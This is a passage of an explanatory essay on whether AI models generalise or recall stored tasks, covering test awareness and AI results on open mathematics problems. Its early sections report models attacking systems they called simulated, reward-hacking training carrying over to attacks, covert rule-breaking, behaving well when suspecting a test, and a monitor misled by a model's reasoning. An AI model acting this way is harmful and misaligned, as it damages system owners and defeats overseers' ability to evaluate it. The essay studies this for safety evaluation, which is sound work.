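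### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In one test in AISI's December 2026 report on monitoring, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

A clean test result establishes much less if the model suspects that it is being tested. Suppose a model does no harm in 1,000 test runs. If every run is representative of ordinary use, the true rate of harm is very probably below 0.3%. If the model suspects a test in 960 runs and only the other 40 are representative, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 runs without writing it down.

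A model that recognises a test has matched the request to a familiar kind of task, and the effect on its behaviour depends on which kind. In AISI's replays, models that suspected an alignment test generally did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this suspicion may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Claude models. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it was too aware of the simulation.

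Believing that the situation was a simulated hacking exercise seemed to have the opposite effect. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Whenever a model took such actions, it treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning.

The models were right that those targets were simulated, so they might behave differently with real ones. But the incidents showed that a model can describe a real system as simulated and attack it. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said it was in a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects an alignment test deserves less weight, because the suspicion may have caused it.

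### Teaching cases or teaching reasons

If models can match requests to the wrong cases, developers might do better to teach them why the rules exist. OpenAI moved in this direction in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). The Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The new version is organised around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, because OpenAI thinks more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI is also exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter, but the new document is a statement of intent and doesn't show that teaching reasons prepares models for new requests better than teaching cases does.

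An earlier experiment gives some support. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written principles against covert rule-breaking before acting. Across 26 tests unlike those used in training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that it caused part of the drop.

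Training on varied cases can also carry over to new situations. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained on a wider range of exercises about appropriate limits. In one type of exercise, the task was impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 when the two versions split during training, and it fell to 4.1 in the released model and about 2.8 in the version with the wider range of exercises. This resembles the small transformers that learned a general method once their training tasks were varied enough, but a lower score on a handful of scenarios is much weaker evidence of a general method.

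Misbehaviour learned in training can also carry over to new situations. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to earn a reward). In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

To compare the effects of reasons and cases directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same situations and approved responses, but give only one copy the reasons for those responses. The most useful test requests would be those where the reason and the nearest training case favour different responses. For example, every training case about medical records might involve a stranger whom the model should refuse, while the test request comes from a doctor giving emergency treatment to an unconscious patient. The nearest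 case favours refusal, but the reason for refusing strangers, to protect the patient, favours giving the doctor the record.

### Forecasting with a detector

No one appears to have used a function vector, an analysis of attention heads or a probe for retrieval to predict how a model will treat a new high-stakes request. Anthropic did examine its models' internals, but only after the incidents. One of its tools turns a model's activations into written descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these the descriptions indicated a real environment. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions. Anthropic also ran classifiers that detect hacking from activations, which flagged more than 40% of the steps in each of the three incidents it tested. These classifiers can detect an attack, but not whether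 the model has correctly identified what kind of situation it is in.

Relying on the model's reasoning is also risky. A monitor that saw Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. When a model writes "this is a simulation", it may be justifying an action it would have taken anyway, so a forecast based on that sentence could be wrong.

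The replays are closer to a usable method. Like counterfactual tasks, they change one thing at a time and measure the effect. From the results for Opus 4.7, a tester could predict that in a new setting, such as a hospital's network, the model would respond to a notice prohibiting access but not to further signs that the hospital was real. The tester would have to record such predictions before running the new requests, then compare them with a simpler forecast that the model will treat each request like the most similar one already tested. A detector of retrieval would be useful for safety if its readings made those forecasts more accurate.

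## What does the distinction imply for claims that a model is general?

People who call a model general usually point to its high scores on many different tests. But a model can earn a high score by having stored nearly all the tasks in a test or by being good at new ones. Let c be the share of a test's tasks that lie in K, r the model's accuracy on those tasks, and s its accuracy on the rest. Then

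score = c·r + (1 − c)·s

Suppose two models get 95% of the tasks they have stored right. Model A has stored 90% of the tasks in a test and gets 5% of the others right. Model B has stored only half but gets 77% of the others right. Both score 86% on the test. On a different set of tasks, of which each model has stored only a fifth, A would score 23% and B 81%. A developer can also raise a model's test score by training it on more tasks like those in the test, so that it has stored more of them, but this may not improve its accuracy on tasks it hasn't stored.

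### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by skill at particular tasks. Skill depends on prior knowledge and experience, so a developer with unlimited training data can produce a system with any level of skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used some general ability to learn it, but we can't assume the same of a chess program. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

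He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. If we leave out his weights for the value of each task and the level of skill it requires, his measure is the average over a range of tasks of

GD / (P + E)

GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the fraction of a task's solution that goes beyond what solves the practice examples. P is the fraction that the system had at the start, and E is the relevant information it gained from experience. Suppose two models master a task with a GD of 0.6, so they score equally on an ordinary test. If one started with most of the solution (P = 0.9, E = 0.1), dividing GD by P + E gives 0.6. If the other started with little and learned quickly (P = 0.1, E = 0.2), the same calculation gives 2.

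A language model's stored tasks count towards P, so the model gets much less credit for retrieving a task than for inferring a new one. But nobody can calculate P for a large model without a full K.

Chollet uses "generality" to mean the ability to handle entirely new tasks anywhere in the range of human experience. He also distinguishes tasks that are new only to the system from tasks that are also new to its developers, because developers who know a test can build their own solutions into the system.

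### Is recombination enough?

Chollet describes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as the most prominent supporter of a rival view. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky described the mind as a collection of special-purpose programs. He had earlier defined AI as making machines do what would require intelligence in a person, regardless of how they do it. By that standard, a model that has stored enough tasks and can combine them could be as general as anyone needs.

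A model can do a lot by recombining methods it already knows. With 1,000 stored methods, it can form a billion sequences of three. Most of these are useless, so the hard part is choosing a good one. A model that chooses well may deserve to be called intelligent even if none of the methods in the sequence is new.

People may work in much the same way. The mathematician Roman Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians apply the same few tricks again and again. He was writing in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematical results that October. One of his own tricks is to replace a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. He found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that seemed to him as far apart as problems could be,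 and called the solutions "deeply creative". If reusing a trick in an unexpected place is a sign of general ability in Sauer, it is arguably one in a model too. However, Sauer doesn't claim that reusing tricks is all mathematicians do.

Chollet thinks the mind is probably neither a collection of special-purpose programs nor a blank slate that can learn anything. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, distinguishes more sharply between people and models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the reasoning of leading models as limited by the knowledge they cover, and *ARC-AGI-3* adds that human reasoning has no such limit.

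*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that performance-based definitions of generality may be loose enough for existing systems to pass trivially. Chollet's definition may instead be so narrow that its benchmark measures only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

### The Erdős problems of October 2025

Open problems in mathematics are a useful test case because mathematicians can check a solution and then search for an earlier one. An episode in October 2025 showed the risk of announcing a result without that search.

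The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the many problems Paul Erdős posed as open or solved. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke first wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom didn't know about, and "open" on his site meant only that he was unaware of a solution. The announcement soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

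In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney report that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems labeled "open" and published partial progress on ten more. They explain that the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. GPT-5 was good at searching the literature, which is useful, but the ten solutions were not evidence that it could solve an open problem.

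Later claims also had to be checked for existing solutions. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), some Erdős problems credited to AI in this period had already been solved. Problem 397 had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. Problem 728 was open, but it was minor and was solved with known methods.

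*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often a result that looks new has a precedent. It sorts AI solutions to Erdős problems by whether anyone has identified comparable work. Among solutions that involved little human help and had no known precedent beforehand, people later found comparable work for about three in ten. Some of the rest may also have precedents that nobody has found yet.

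### Three results with no solution to retrieve

Three famous results of 2026 are much better evidence, because many mathematicians had worked on the problems and none had published a solution.

**The unit distance conjecture.** In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, give five such pairs when they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. For large n, Erdős had an arrangement based on a square grid, and he conjectured that no other arrangement could give substantially more such pairs.

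Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) points out that the disproof uses ideas from algebraic number theory. An expert in that field looking for a counterexample would probably have found one, but these experts had little reason to look, and most people who worked on the problem were trying to prove the conjecture. If K contains the relevant number theory, the disproof looks like recombination. This account also weakens the foundation's contrast between people and models, since people seem to have missed the answer for 80 years partly because they lacked the right knowledge.

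The combination itself was new and valuable. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the core technique within a week and disproved another major conjecture. If people working on such problems had already known the technique, they would probably have used it sooner.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which send each point to a new one by adding and multiplying its coordinates. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, (x, y) → (x − y², y). The original map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

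In July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved this in three or more dimensions. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) covered the result in the week it appeared. The two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, remains open.

The map can be checked quickly, but finding it was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have succeeded. The essay on Schneier's site suggests that the model combined an extensive search with a learned intuition about where to look. The search could be a stored procedure. The intuition is harder to classify because it must have come from training on other mathematics, and the finished counterexample doesn't show how the model chose it.

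On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. This 1859 conjecture places all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are distributed, on a single line. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

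*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a proof that Claude cannot have memorised, since none existed before. But the proof is evidence about a mathematician and a model working together. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

The Lean check also does not show where the ideas came from. To find out, mathematicians would have to search earlier work for each definition and intermediate result. That is more practical with a 76,000-line version posted five days later, which Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirms. Such a study would help update the judgment in the August essay on Schneier's site that AI was strong at recombining ideas but had not yet developed a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

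### New answers from old methods

The answer was new in all three cases, which rules out answer recall but not reuse of a known method. The elliptic curve records of 2026 are an example of such reuse.

The equation y² = x³ − 2 defines an elliptic curve. A standard construction uses its solution x = 3, y = 5 to produce infinitely many others in fractions. A curve's rank is the number of independent solutions of this kind needed to generate the rest, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Curves of large rank are hard to find, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes them among its open problems. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), the searches relied on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The curves were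 new, but if K contains Elkies's technique, finding them meant applying a stored method to new cases.

The objection that a model "only recombined" known ideas has some merit when K contains published methods like this one, but none when K contains only the rules of logic, because every proof, including those by people, recombines those rules.

### Rates of success and kinds of result

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls results like the unit distance disproof an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to mathematical research. A claim that a model is general needs more evidence, because it concerns how often the model succeeds and on how wide a range of problems.

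*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems, of which 63% were solved in full and another 27% in special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 major open problems, so the release covers about 9% of them. That is an extraordinary result for problems that had defeated mathematicians, but a reader who saw only those 372 problems could not tell whether the model solves most open problems or only a few.

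djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, used a list that doesn't depend on what a company chooses to publish. The analysis, published in December, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Mathematicians had presumably already tried the obvious methods on problems this well known, so the solutions probably required at least a combination that they had missed.

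The same analysis tested whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, and found that they made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's release. So the successes of 2026 don't come mostly from searching for counterexamples. Such successes would fit a model that searches quickly through many candidates, because a single example can disprove a general statement, while a proof has to cover every case.

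These shares don't measure how new the methods were, though, because a proof can follow a standard route and a counterexample can depend on an unexpected idea, as the one for unit distances did.

### What each kind of evidence can support

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for current models. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate work in a field if they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Mathematics has a vast literature and programs that check proofs. Diplomacy has plenty of recorded history but nothing like a proof checker, so success in mathematics is weak evidence of similar success there.

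When GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize called this meaningful progress towards generalisation. It also repeated that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Success on a set of games can't show that a model meets this definition for every skill, though failure to learn games that people learn easily would show that it doesn't.

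More limited claims are easier to support:

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| High scores on many familiar tests | The model is useful for tasks like those tested | How it handles tasks unlike any it has stored |
| High scores on hidden games | It can quickly learn new games of that type | Whether it learns other kinds of task as quickly |
| A solution to a famous open problem | It can help produce an answer that nobody had | How often it can do so, and how new the method was |
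| The share solved from a list fixed in advance | It solves open problems in that field at a known rate | Whether the rate holds in fields without exact checking |
| Quick mastery of a method invented after its training | It acquires some new skills efficiently | Whether it could invent such a method |

The evidence in the last row comes closest to Chollet's definition, and researchers could use the unit distance disproof to collect it. They would show the disproof to a model whose training data ended before May 2026, then give it open problems from that time, including the conjecture that people disproved a week later, without revealing which problems the technique helps with. A second copy of the model would get the same problems but not the disproof. If only the first copy solved the related conjecture, it would have learned to use a new technique from one example. The model would still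 use its stored number theory, so P would not be zero, but it could not have stored the technique itself.
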